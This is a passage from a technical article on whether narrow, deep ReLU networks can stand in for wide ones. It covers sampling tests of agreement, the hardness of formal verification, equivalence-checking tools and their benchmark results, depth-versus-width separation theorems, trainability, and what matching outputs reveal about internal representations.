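The confidence level limits how often a bad surrogate passes the test, but a surrogate that passes may still be likely to be bad. Suppose engineers test 1,000 surrogates that all fail on exactly 0.1% of inputs, using 2,995 fresh inputs for each. About 50 will pass by chance. To keep the chance of passing any bad candidate below 5%, the engineers can divide $\alpha$ by the number of candidates. Each test then requires 9,899 inputs, only about three times as many.

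A tester can also decide in advance to allow one failure, which raises the required sample size for $\delta=0.001$ from 2,995 to about 4,740.

### Samples that mislead

The calculation assumes that the surrogate was fixed before the sample was drawn. If the surrogate was trained on the same inputs, it may have memorised the target's outputs on them, and could then match the target on the whole sample but almost nowhere else.

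A correction for this exists, but it is expensive. At most $2^b$ different surrogates have a description of $b$ bits. Each one that fails on a share $\delta$ of inputs or more matches the target on the whole sample with probability at most $(1-\delta)^n$, so the chance that any of them does is at most $2^b(1-\delta)^n$. Keeping this below $\alpha$ takes about

$$n=\frac{b\ln2+\ln(1/\alpha)}{\delta}$$

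inputs. For a surrogate with 250,000 weights of four bits each, $b$ is a million, and $\delta=0.001$ takes about 693 million training inputs. A fresh sample of 2,995 does the same job. A test set wears out in a similar way if engineers keep adjusting the surrogate until it passes.

Dependent inputs provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. Suppose 3,000 video frames come from ten clips, and the surrogate either works on a whole clip or fails on all of it. The sample is then equivalent to ten draws, and finding no failures only shows that the failure rate is below 26%. The bound also applies only to the distribution that produced the sample, and a change in the data can raise the failure rate, as described earlier.

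A sample with no failures also doesn't protect against someone looking for them. The earlier surrogate for the halving function passes a test of 2,995 inputs more than 99.7% of the time, but someone searching can quickly find an input on which it fails.

### Agreement as a verification question

A tester has to look at the weights to establish that two networks agree on every input. The two networks can be combined into a single larger one by running them side by side on the same input and adding a last layer that subtracts one output from the other. If one network has fewer layers, extra layers can carry its output along unchanged. Uniform agreement then means that the output of this difference network always stays within $[-\varepsilon, \varepsilon]$. Checking this is a standard problem for a neural network verifier, a program that tries to prove statements about all inputs in a region.

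Many verifiers start by computing a range for each neuron's weighted sum over the region. If the sum is always positive, the ReLU has no effect, and if it is always negative, the neuron outputs zero. If the range includes both signs, the verifier encloses the ReLU's graph between straight lines, which makes later ranges too wide. If the final range still lies within $\pm\varepsilon$, the proof is complete. Otherwise the verifier splits the region, or treats the two signs of a neuron as separate cases, and tries again. In the worst case, $k$ neurons of uncertain sign lead to $2^k$ cases.

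The difference network contains the target as well as the surrogate, so a narrow surrogate does not make it narrow. Even a narrow difference network could still be hard to check. In *Iterated Narrow Networks* (November 2026), Bournez, Cohen and Wurm proved that deciding whether a feedforward ReLU network maps some input in one given region to an output in another is NP-complete already at width 4. A fast method that worked for all such networks would also give a fast method for every other problem in NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions are easy to check.

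### How a puzzle becomes a narrow network

Their proof makes a network simulate a Turing machine, an idealised computer. A month earlier, Bournez and colleagues had proved nearly the same result in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, with a more direct proof that needs only one input. That proof starts from 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT problem consists of clauses such as "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$", and the question is whether some choice of true and false values satisfies all of them.

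The input $x$ encodes a choice of values as digits in base 4, with 1 for true and 3 for false. For three variables with the values true, false and true, the code is

$$x=\tfrac14+\tfrac3{16}+\tfrac1{64}=0.453125.$$

The network reads the digits one after another, checks the clauses in turn and records any that are false. Valid codes never use the digits 0 and 2, which leaves gaps for the network's ramps, so the network can read valid codes without error, as in the base-3 system described earlier.

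A verifier must consider every real number between 0 and 1, including those between the valid codes. At those inputs, the network might compute a half-true value for a variable and count a clause as satisfied when no true-or-false assignment satisfies it. To prevent this, one neuron in each layer carries an error signal that is zero only at the valid codes and at inputs close enough to them that the network can still recover the digits. The final output is zero for some $x$ exactly when the puzzle has a solution. The network is only polynomially larger than the puzzle, so a fast verifier for width-4 networks would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

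The same hardness applies to comparing two networks. Neither paper spells out this step, but it is short. Let $N$ be the network built from a puzzle, and let

$$M(x)=\varepsilon\,\sigma\big(1-|N(x)|\big).$$

Two more narrow layers are enough to compute $M$. Its values lie between 0 and $\varepsilon$, and it equals $\varepsilon$ exactly where $N(x)=0$. So $M$ differs from the zero network by less than $\varepsilon$ everywhere if and only if the puzzle has no solution. Even comparing a width-4 network with the constant zero is therefore hard in the worst case.

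A narrow network can still be hard to verify if it is deep. A chain of 50 triangle functions has width 2 but more than 500 trillion peaks, and a verifier may have to rule out a violation at each of them. At width 1, the output can only rise or only fall, and verification takes polynomial time. For inputs anywhere in $[0,1]$, the complexity at widths 2 and 3 is still open. Allowing some tolerance in the property does not make verification tractable in general. Bournez and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete at width 6 even when the verifier may give either answer in borderline cases. If a width-4 network receives its own output as input with no limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can decide in every case whether the output ever enters a given region.

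Finding the exact failure rate looks harder still. Counting the valid codes that give output zero is #P-complete at width 3, so it is as hard as counting the solutions of a 3-SAT formula. Sampling avoids this difficulty because it only estimates the rate, with a small risk of being wrong.

These theorems do not rule out verification in practice. They show that no method is fast on every narrow network unless all problems in NP have fast solutions, but trained networks may not resemble the ones in the proofs. Brute force also works on small networks. A network with five hidden layers of width 4 has 20 neurons and at most about a million combinations of active and inactive neurons, and a computer can check each with linear programming. With 50 such layers, the upper bound rises to $2^{200}$ combinations.

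### What current tools can verify

The annual verification competition gives an idea of current practice. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner was α,β-CROWN, a general verifier that computes ranges on graphics processors and splits cases. The time limits for all questions in a benchmark may total at most six hours. One benchmark uses an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and its questions range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values. Another uses small vision transformers with two or three layers and allows each colour value to change by at most 1/255. The questions in both benchmarks concern small regions around particular pictures. A new file format also lets one question refer to several networks, so a user can state an equivalence directly.

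General verifiers tend to do badly at checking equivalence when they bound each network separately. If both networks compute $\sigma(x)$ for $x$ between −1 and 1, each output lies between 0 and 1. From these ranges alone, a verifier can conclude only that the difference lies between −1 and 1, although it is always zero. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) uses a similar example with two identical networks.

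Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, avoid much of this loss by tracking the difference from layer to layer. If $h$ and $h'$ are the outputs of corresponding layers and $W$ and $W'$ the next weights, then, apart from the biases,

$$Wh-W'h'=W(h-h')+(W-W')h'.$$

Both terms on the right are small if the networks have been close up to this layer and have similar weights. The tool VeryDiff keeps a separate set of bounds for this difference. On a family of pruned digit classifiers, this raised the number of proofs of agreement from 23 to 352.

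The next table shows VeryDiff's results with two minutes per question on a single thread of a desktop processor. The collision-avoidance networks have five inputs and 50 neurons per hidden layer. The digit classifiers have 784 inputs, and the questions about them concern either small changes to every pixel of a given picture or arbitrary changes to between 15 and 24 pixels.

| Original and pruned networks | $\varepsilon$ | Questions | Agreement proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
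|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aircraft collision avoidance | 0.05 | 306 | 150 | 153 | 3 |
| digits, two hidden layers of 100 | 1 | 701 | 352 | 62 | 287 |
| digits, pruned and retrained, up to three hidden layers of 1,024 | 1 | 3,200 | 484 | 310 | 2,406 |

α,β-CROWN proved agreement 121 times on the first family and 175 times on the second. For the digit classifiers, it found 110 counterexamples, while VeryDiff found 62. In the third family, where further training had moved the weights apart, three quarters of the questions remained unresolved.

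VeryDiff requires two networks with the same number of layers, and it helps most when their weights are similar. It therefore suits surrogates made by pruning or rounding the target, but not a student trained from scratch. It is even less suited to Vardi and colleagues' surrogate, which can have billions of layers when the target has ten.

Teuber and colleagues also tried much larger regions, on small classifiers of particle collisions with 16 inputs. The pruned network had to choose the same class as the original wherever the original's confidence exceeded a threshold, in boxes reaching up to three standard deviations from the mean. Out of 1,600 such questions with a ten-minute limit, VeryDiff proved agreement in 77 and found counterexamples in 1,427. Many of these disagreements are unsurprising, because some of the pruned networks had lost much of their accuracy. One counterexample refutes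 agreement throughout a box, but it doesn't show how often the networks disagree on data.

Rounding errors are another gap, because verifiers mostly reason about exact real numbers. Teuber and colleagues note that none of the available equivalence tools has a sound argument for floating-point arithmetic. The competition's organisers now accept a counterexample as definitive only if it exactly violates the property when they run it in a fixed software environment. Even that result can depend on the software in borderline cases.

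Larger networks remain difficult to verify in general. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes scaling beyond a few million neurons as a challenge. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) addresses much bigger networks, but it compares two implementations of the same model, where algebraic rules can transform one computation into the other. If the user needs only one property of the surrogate, rather than agreement with the original network, a verifier can check that property directly, and *MUC-G4* (2025) saves work by reusing parts of the proof for the original network.

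### Agreement on most of a region

Uniform verification fails if the two networks differ by more than $\varepsilon$ on even one input, however rare. *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) instead certifies that a pruned or rounded network stays within $\varepsilon$ of the original on at least a fraction $\gamma$ of a region's volume. This is $(\varepsilon,1-\gamma)$ agreement under the uniform distribution on the region.

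SimCert, their tool, first finds two linear functions of the input that enclose the difference between the networks. It then bounds how often these functions leave the range from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$. In one of the paper's examples, $x$ is uniform on $[-1,1]$, $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, and the difference lies between

$$0.09x-0.45\qquad\text{and}\qquad0.03x+0.40.$$

Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range of the inputs, guarantees agreement on 13.9% of the interval. Bernstein's inequality also uses the variance and guarantees 23.6%. Both figures are lower than the exact share guaranteed by the two lines. The upper line never exceeds 0.5, and the lower one falls below −0.5 only for $x<-0.556$, so the lines guarantee agreement on 77.8% of the interval. The inequalities are useful when there are many inputs, because the exact share is then harder to compute.

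Li and colleagues applied the method to a network with five layers of 2,048 neurons that classifies small colour images. They let 30 randomly chosen pixels vary and measured the largest radius for which the method gave a guarantee. After 5% pruning, with $\varepsilon=0.075$, the radius was 0.310 for agreement on all inputs and 0.372 for agreement on 99.99% of the volume. Across four levels of pruning, requiring agreement on only 99.99% of the volume enlarged the radius by 9% to 20%.

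The method assumes that the inputs vary independently, but neighbouring pixels in real pictures are correlated. For other data in the same region, a density ratio of $\kappa$ multiplies the bound on the failure rate by $\kappa$, so a certificate with $\gamma=0.9999$ is useful only if $\kappa$ is well below 10,000.

### Pruning by weighted chance

Some compression methods have a built-in guarantee. Wang and colleagues' derivative matching has one that covers every input in a region without using data. Baykal and colleagues (2019) instead randomly select which of a network's connections to keep, using data to decide which ones are more likely to be chosen. The probability in their guarantee is over both a random input and the random choices made during pruning.

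A single neuron shows why the data help. Suppose its connections contribute non-negative amounts $c_1(x),c_2(x),\dots$ to a total $S(x)$. We draw $m$ connections, choosing connection $j$ with probability $q_j$ each time, and divide the weight of each drawn connection by $mq_j$. For every input $x$, the new total equals $S(x)$ on average.

How much it varies depends on the probabilities. Let $s_j$ be the largest share $c_j(x)/S(x)$ that connection $j$ reaches on a sample of data, and make $q_j$ proportional to $s_j$. On any input where no connection exceeds its recorded share, the relative standard deviation of the new total is at most

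$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_j s_j}{m}}.$$

If a neuron has 10,000 connections and the recorded shares add up to 4, then 1,600 draws reduce the root-mean-square relative error of the total to 5% and remove at least 84% of the connections. By Chebyshev's inequality, the total is off by more than 20% with probability at most 6.25%. Connections with negative weights need a separate selection, and in a deep network the errors of successive layers add up.

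The bound can fail because the draws were unlucky or because an input gives some connection an unusually large share. The failure probability $\delta$ is taken jointly over the draws and the input. By the earlier argument about random surrogates, most networks produced this way cannot fail on much more than a fraction $\delta$ of inputs, but a particular one might. Once pruning is finished, a fresh sample can test that network.

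More recent work makes other assumptions about the data. Wang and colleagues mention a 2026 method by Zhang and Saab that compresses a network's weight matrices when its layers' outputs lie close to a low-dimensional space.

| Route | What it assumes | What it shows | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| fresh random inputs | independent draws from the distribution in use, and a surrogate fixed beforehand | a failure rate below $\delta$, with confidence $1-\alpha$ | about $\ln(1/\alpha)/\delta$ runs of both networks |
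| formal verification | known weights and, usually, exact arithmetic | agreement on every input in a region, or a counterexample | minutes for small networks and regions, exponential time at worst |
| SimCert | known weights and independent inputs | agreement on a share $\gamma$ of a region's volume | a calculation of bounds for each region |
| pruning by weighted chance | data that reveal how much each connection can matter | a small error with high probability over inputs and random choices | a data sample, and more connections for a smaller error |

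## What the existence of a narrow surrogate shows

A match between two networks, whether proved or measured on fresh inputs, limits how much their average performance can differ. People may go further and infer from the existence of a narrow surrogate that depth is more useful than width, that the target was simple, that training would find the surrogate, or that both networks work the same way inside.

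### Losses and decisions

Suppose a loss function $\ell$ gives each output a penalty between 0 and $M$, and changing the output by $r$ changes the penalty by at most $Kr$. If the surrogate and the target agree $(\varepsilon,\delta)$, then

$$\big|\mathbb E[\ell(\mathcal N(x))]-\mathbb E[\ell(\mathcal N_0(x))]\big|\le K\varepsilon+\delta M.$$

On inputs where the outputs are within $\varepsilon$ of each other, the penalties differ by at most $K\varepsilon$. The other inputs have probability at most $\delta$, and on those the penalties differ by at most $M$. The argument still works if the penalty also depends on a correct answer that varies from input to input.

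For example, suppose the correct answers lie between −1 and 1 and both networks' outputs are clipped to that range. The squared error is then at most 4 and has slope at most 4. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.0001$, the two mean squared errors differ by at most 0.0404, which is a weak guarantee if the target's own error is 0.05. Almost all of this bound comes from $\varepsilon$, and reducing $\varepsilon$ to $10^{-6}$ lowers the bound to about 0.0004. In the earlier example of a target with width 1,000 and depth 10, this smaller $\varepsilon$ makes the surrogate only about 7% deeper.

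The earlier bound for decisions at a threshold also applies when a system chooses between two classes by the sign of the output. Outputs within $\varepsilon$ of each other can have different signs only if the target's output is within $\varepsilon$ of zero, so

$$\Pr(\text{the decisions differ})\le\delta+\Pr\big(|\mathcal N_0(x)|\le\varepsilon\big).$$

If the target's output is that close to zero on 0.4% of inputs and $\delta=0.0001$, at most 0.41% of decisions change. If the target is right 95% of the time, the surrogate is therefore right between 94.59% and 95.41% of the time.

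Reducing $\varepsilon$ does not always make the last term small, because a ReLU network can output exactly zero on a large region. For example, suppose the target is $\sigma(x_1-0.5)$ with $x_1$ uniform on $[-1,1]$, and the system accepts an input when the output is positive. The system rejects 75% of inputs when it uses the target, but accepts every input when it uses a surrogate whose output is always $10^{-9}$ higher. Moving the threshold to 0.001 solves the problem here, since the target rarely outputs a value very close to 0.001.

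### Whether depth is worth more than width

Vardi and colleagues conclude that depth matters more than width for what ReLU networks can express. They argue that approximating some deep networks with shallower ones takes exponentially many neurons, whereas every wide network can be approximated by a narrow one that is only polynomially larger. Both claims must measure approximation error in comparable ways, since a function could be hard to approximate on average but easy to match on most inputs.

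Telgarsky's theorem passes this check. It shows that every ReLU network with at most $k$ layers and $2^k$ neurons has an average error of at least $\frac1{64}$ on the unit cube. The uniform distribution on that cube has a bounded density, so the narrow surrogate, once clipped, can achieve arbitrarily small average error under the same distribution.

The lower bound also applies to high-probability agreement. Telgarsky's deep network has outputs between 0 and 1. If a shallow network achieves $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ agreement with it, clipping the shallow network's output to that range gives an average error of at most $\varepsilon+\delta$. Clipping adds one layer and two neurons, so a network with $k-1$ layers and $2^k-2$ neurons cannot achieve agreement with $\varepsilon+\delta<\frac1{64}$.

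| $k$ | Layers of the deep network | Its neurons | A $k$-layer network needs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,008 | 3,012 | 1,024 neurons |
| 13 | 4,402 | 6,603 | 8,192 neurons |
| 20 | 16,008 | 24,012 | 1.0 million neurons |
| 30 | 54,008 | 81,012 | 1.1 billion neurons |

For $k$ up to 12, the theorem does not even show that the shallow network needs more neurons than the deep one.

Eldan and Shamir's separation of depth 3 from depth 2 fits less well. Their lower bound concerns the mean squared error, and clipping a two-layer network's output adds a third layer. The theorem therefore leaves open whether a small two-layer network could match their function on nearly all inputs and have very large errors on the rest. Their inputs also come from a distribution with unbounded support, but this is a smaller problem because the density never exceeds 1 and a large enough cube contains almost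 all of the probability.

A recent theorem removes both difficulties. Safran (2026), in *Every Layer Counts*, proved that for every fixed depth $k\ge2$ there are functions that a network of depth $k+1$ computes with width of order $d^4$, while a network of depth $k$ and width at most

$$\frac{2^d}{2d(k-1)}$$

has a mean squared error of at least $\frac1{24}$. For $d=50$ and $k=3$, that width is 5.6 trillion, and $d^4$ is 6.25 million. Before this, nobody had an exponential separation between two fixed depths when the shallower one was at least 3.

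The construction starts with the ridge $1-|x_1|$ on a cube. It places $2^d$ small copies of the ridge near the corners of a larger cube, shifted slightly so that no hyperplane cuts more than $d$ of them. Each first-layer neuron switches on or off along one hyperplane, so $w$ neurons can cut at most $wd$ copies. On each of the remaining copies, the first layer only computes weighted sums and can be merged with the second, leaving a network with one layer fewer that must still compute the original ridge. Each repetition of the copying raises the depth a narrow network needs by one.

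The same proof rules out high-probability agreement, although Safran does not state this. After all the merging, an affine function (a weighted sum plus a constant) has to match the ridge. The ridge has slope 1 on one side and −1 on the other, and the affine function's slope must differ from one of these by at least 1. On that side, it stays within $\varepsilon$ of the ridge over a length of at most $2\varepsilon$. It therefore fails on at least a fraction $\frac12-\varepsilon$ of the cube. At the width above, the first layers leave at least half of the copies unaffected, so a network of depth $k$ fails with probability at least

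$$\tfrac12\big(\tfrac12-\varepsilon\big).$$

With $\varepsilon=0.01$, this is 24.5%.

The narrow surrogate also works on these data. They are uniform on a collection of cubes, so their density is bounded. Their distance from the origin is $2^{d^3}$, up to constants in the exponent. The surrogate's depth depends on the logarithm of that distance, so the depth stays polynomial in $d$. Both premises therefore hold for the same distribution and the same standard of agreement.

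### Objections to the comparison

The narrow network's size is polynomial even when counted in bits, which addresses the objection that it uses huge weights to replace width with precision. It has about $n^2L^2$ weights of up to about $nL$ bits each, or $n^3L^3$ bits in total, ignoring logarithmic factors. The version with weights of at most 2 is also polynomial in size. Allowing huge weights doesn't bias the comparison toward the narrow network, since Eldan and Shamir, and also Safran, allow the shallow network weights of any size. Vardi and Shamir's method for replacing huge weights with polynomial ones is only limited help against the objection, because it applies to networks of constant depth.

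Another objection is that nobody builds networks with billions of layers. This does not refute the theorems, which compare how fast sizes grow, but it limits their practical use. An engineer with a fixed budget cannot use them to decide whether 40 narrow layers are better than 20 wide ones.

The surrogate's extra factor of $L$ in parameters doesn't affect a comparison between polynomial and exponential growth. Lu, Pu and colleagues note that, by their lower bound, narrowing a network sometimes requires more than proportionally many neurons, so replacing width with depth doesn't always save neurons.

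A more serious weakness is that the first premise relies on extreme functions or data. Telgarsky's function has slope $2^{k^3+4}$. Safran's has slope at most 1, but only because the inputs are exponentially far apart, and shrinking them to a normal scale makes the function exponentially steep. Safran also cites a result by Daniel Hsu and colleagues about ordinary data. If the inputs are uniform on $[-1,1]^d$, a two-layer network of polynomial width can approximate any function with a fixed Lipschitz constant to any fixed accuracy.

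Vardi and Shamir explain why it is hard to prove more for well-behaved functions and data. They relate neural networks to threshold circuits, which are networks with binary inputs whose neurons output only 0 or 1. Their small-weight version of a network of depth $k'$ has $3k'+3$ layers, and a threshold circuit can compute what all but the first and last layers compute. If a circuit of depth $k-2$ could compute the same thing, a network of depth $k$ could replace the whole network. So if a function needs more than depth $k$, some function computed by a threshold circuit needs more than depth $k-2$.

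Separating depth 5 from a larger constant depth would therefore separate threshold circuits of depth 3 from deeper ones, a longstanding open problem. A further obstacle applies from depth 6 on. In 1997, Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich showed that most known proof techniques cannot establish limits on circuits that compute pseudorandom functions, if such functions exist. Threshold circuits of depth 4 seem able to compute them.

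The barrier applies only if most of the data lie within a polynomial distance of the origin, and Safran's data do not. The barrier also does not cover separations of depth 4 from depth 3, which Safran suggests as the natural next case.

In *Size and Depth Separation in Approximating Benign Functions with Neural Networks*, Vardi, Reichman and colleagues (2021) extend the barrier to comparisons between constant and growing depth. They call a function benign if its slope is at most polynomial in $d$ and a computer can evaluate it in exponential time. A proof that polynomial-size networks of depth 4 cannot approximate some benign function would solve an open problem about circuits.

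The case that depth is worth more than width is solid when we consider all functions that ReLU networks can compute. For gentle functions on ordinary data, it is mostly unproved except when comparing depths 2 and 3.

### Narrow does not mean simple

The theorem applies to every ReLU network, including one with random weights, so the existence of a narrow surrogate doesn't show that the target is simpler than it looks.

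The surrogate is narrow but not small. For a target with $n=1{,}000$ and $L=3$, its depth is of order nine million times a logarithm. With ten inputs, the target has about one million parameters and the surrogate about 57 billion. Each of the surrogate's weights can need about 3,000 bits, again before logarithmic factors. The surrogate runs the target's computation one neuron at a time, using extra depth in place of width.

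No general method could give every target a surrogate with a short description. If one surrogate matched two targets to within $(\varepsilon,\delta)$, the targets would agree to within $(2\varepsilon,2\delta)$. So if there are $2^b$ targets, no two of which agree that closely, each needs a different surrogate. Fewer than $2^b$ descriptions are shorter than $b$ bits, so at least one surrogate takes $b$ bits or more to describe, whatever its shape.

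A surrogate with far fewer parameters than its target would be evidence that the target is simple. For example, Wang and colleagues compressed particular trained sigmoid networks by a factor of about 304. This result is informative about those networks because the same compression would fail for many others.

### Whether training would find it

The construction copies the target's weights into the surrogate instead of searching for them, so the theorem does not address training. Ren, Wang and Lee (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* that a network's ability to approximate a function does not imply that gradient-based training can find the right weights efficiently.

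In 2017, before anyone knew that narrow imitations of polynomial size existed, Lu, Pu and colleagues generated 50 random three-layer target networks for each setting and trained a narrower, deeper network to copy each one. The table gives the largest and average mean squared error across the 50 targets.

| Inputs | Target width | Surrogate width | Surrogate depth | Worst error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
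| 1 | 18 | 16 | 5 | 0.0022 | 0.0003 |
| 1 | 36 | 24 | 6 | 0.0033 | 0.0009 |
| 1 | 50 | 34 | 7 | 0.0056 | 0.0013 |
| 2 | 18 | 16 | 5 | 0.0087 | 0.0020 |
| 2 | 36 | 24 | 6 | 0.0189 | 0.0063 |
| 2 | 50 | 34 | 7 | 0.0301 | 0.0080 |

The targets' values varied on a scale of about 10, so even the largest entry corresponds to a typical error of only 0.17. But the surrogates were at most a third narrower than their targets, and none had more than seven layers. In the last row, the surrogate has 6,087 parameters, while the target has 2,751. The errors also grew with the width of the target and the number of inputs. These results were encouraging at the time, but they are weak evidence about networks with ten neurons per layer and millions of layers.

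Such networks have trouble even before training starts. Suppose the weights start at random, with positive and negative values equally likely, and the biases start at zero. For a given input, each neuron then has an even chance of outputting zero. In a layer of width $w$, all the neurons output zero with probability $2^{-w}$, and every later layer then receives only zeros. The chance that the input still has any effect after $L$ layers is

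$$(1-2^{-w})^L.$$

At width 10, this is 38% after 1,000 layers and 0.006% after 10,000. With 12 billion layers, as in the surrogate for the depth-10 target, it is effectively zero. Dommel and Wegner found that their narrow networks were often constant after training, and they cite a proof by Lu Lu and colleagues that a whole network dies with high probability as its depth grows.

*Deep Network Trainability via Persistent Subspace Orthogonality* (2025) proposes choosing the initial weights so that the network preserves the lengths and angles of small input changes within a suitable subspace. In the paper's experiments, deep ReLU networks initialized this way remained trainable. This removes one obstacle, but a network that trains well may still not learn to pack and unpack digits, which would require weights more precise than ordinary computer arithmetic can represent.

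Ren and colleagues prove that training succeeds for one class of deep targets. Their main example is a function of $d$ inputs, each 1 or −1, that adds up products of two inputs, of four, of eight, and so on, up to the product of all $d$. Their method trains one layer at a time. Each layer combines terms that earlier layers found and keeps those that occur in the target, so about $\log_2 d$ layers are enough. Networks of constant depth and polynomial width, with smooth activations and weights of limited size, cannot approximate these functions. The proof that training succeeds relies on the target's step-by-step structure, which an arbitrary wide network may not have.

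Other theoretical work makes training easier by adding neurons. *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training* (2026) shows how to enlarge any constant-size ReLU architecture, without changing its depth, into one that is at least as powerful and trainable in polynomial time. Vardi and colleagues leave open whether standard training learns the narrow or the wide version of a function more easily.

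### What happens inside

Two networks with the same outputs can reach them in different ways. On the interval $[-1,1]$, for example,

$$\sigma(x)+\sigma(-x)=|x|=2\sigma(x)-\sigma(x+1)+1.$$

The two networks agree exactly on the whole interval, but only the one on the left has a neuron that responds exclusively to negative inputs.

Vardi and colleagues' digit-packing surrogate preserves much more than the target's outputs. After computing each layer of the target, it holds each neuron's rounded value in a known block of digits. If the encoder has read the input correctly, anyone who knows the code can recover all these values. Changing the digits in one block also has the same effect on later layers, up to rounding, as changing the corresponding neuron in the target.

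The values are hard to find without the code, though. Researchers often study a hidden layer with a linear probe, a weighted sum of its neurons that they fit to a property. In the earlier example with blocks of six digits, two neurons had the rounded values 1 and 3, and the packed number was $64\times1+3=67$. A weighted sum that uses this number responds 64 times as strongly to the first neuron as to the second. With blocks of 374 digits, the factor is $2^{374}$, so a linear probe could miss a value that the packed number contains in full.

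Other surrogates need not preserve the target's intermediate values. For example, the target might compute a quantity $s$ in two neurons, then add one neuron's $\sigma(s)$ and subtract the other's. A surrogate can omit $s$ and still produce the same output. Even Vardi and colleagues' exact imitation never holds all the values of a wide layer at once.

Matching outputs on a finite set of examples guarantees even less. In *Constructive Universal Approximation and Finite Sample Memorization by Narrow Deep ReLU Networks*, Hernández and Zuazua (2024) construct a ReLU network with width 2 and $2N+4M-1$ layers that correctly labels each of $N$ distinct points in $M$ classes. For 60,000 pictures of 784 pixels in ten classes, the network has 120,039 layers and 481,684 parameters.

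The first part of their network maps every picture to a different point on a line. The next layers merge points with the same label until one point per class is left, and the last layers move these points to the correct outputs. The construction is the same whether the labels are a trained target's decisions or die rolls. It uses nothing about the target except its outputs on those 60,000 pictures.
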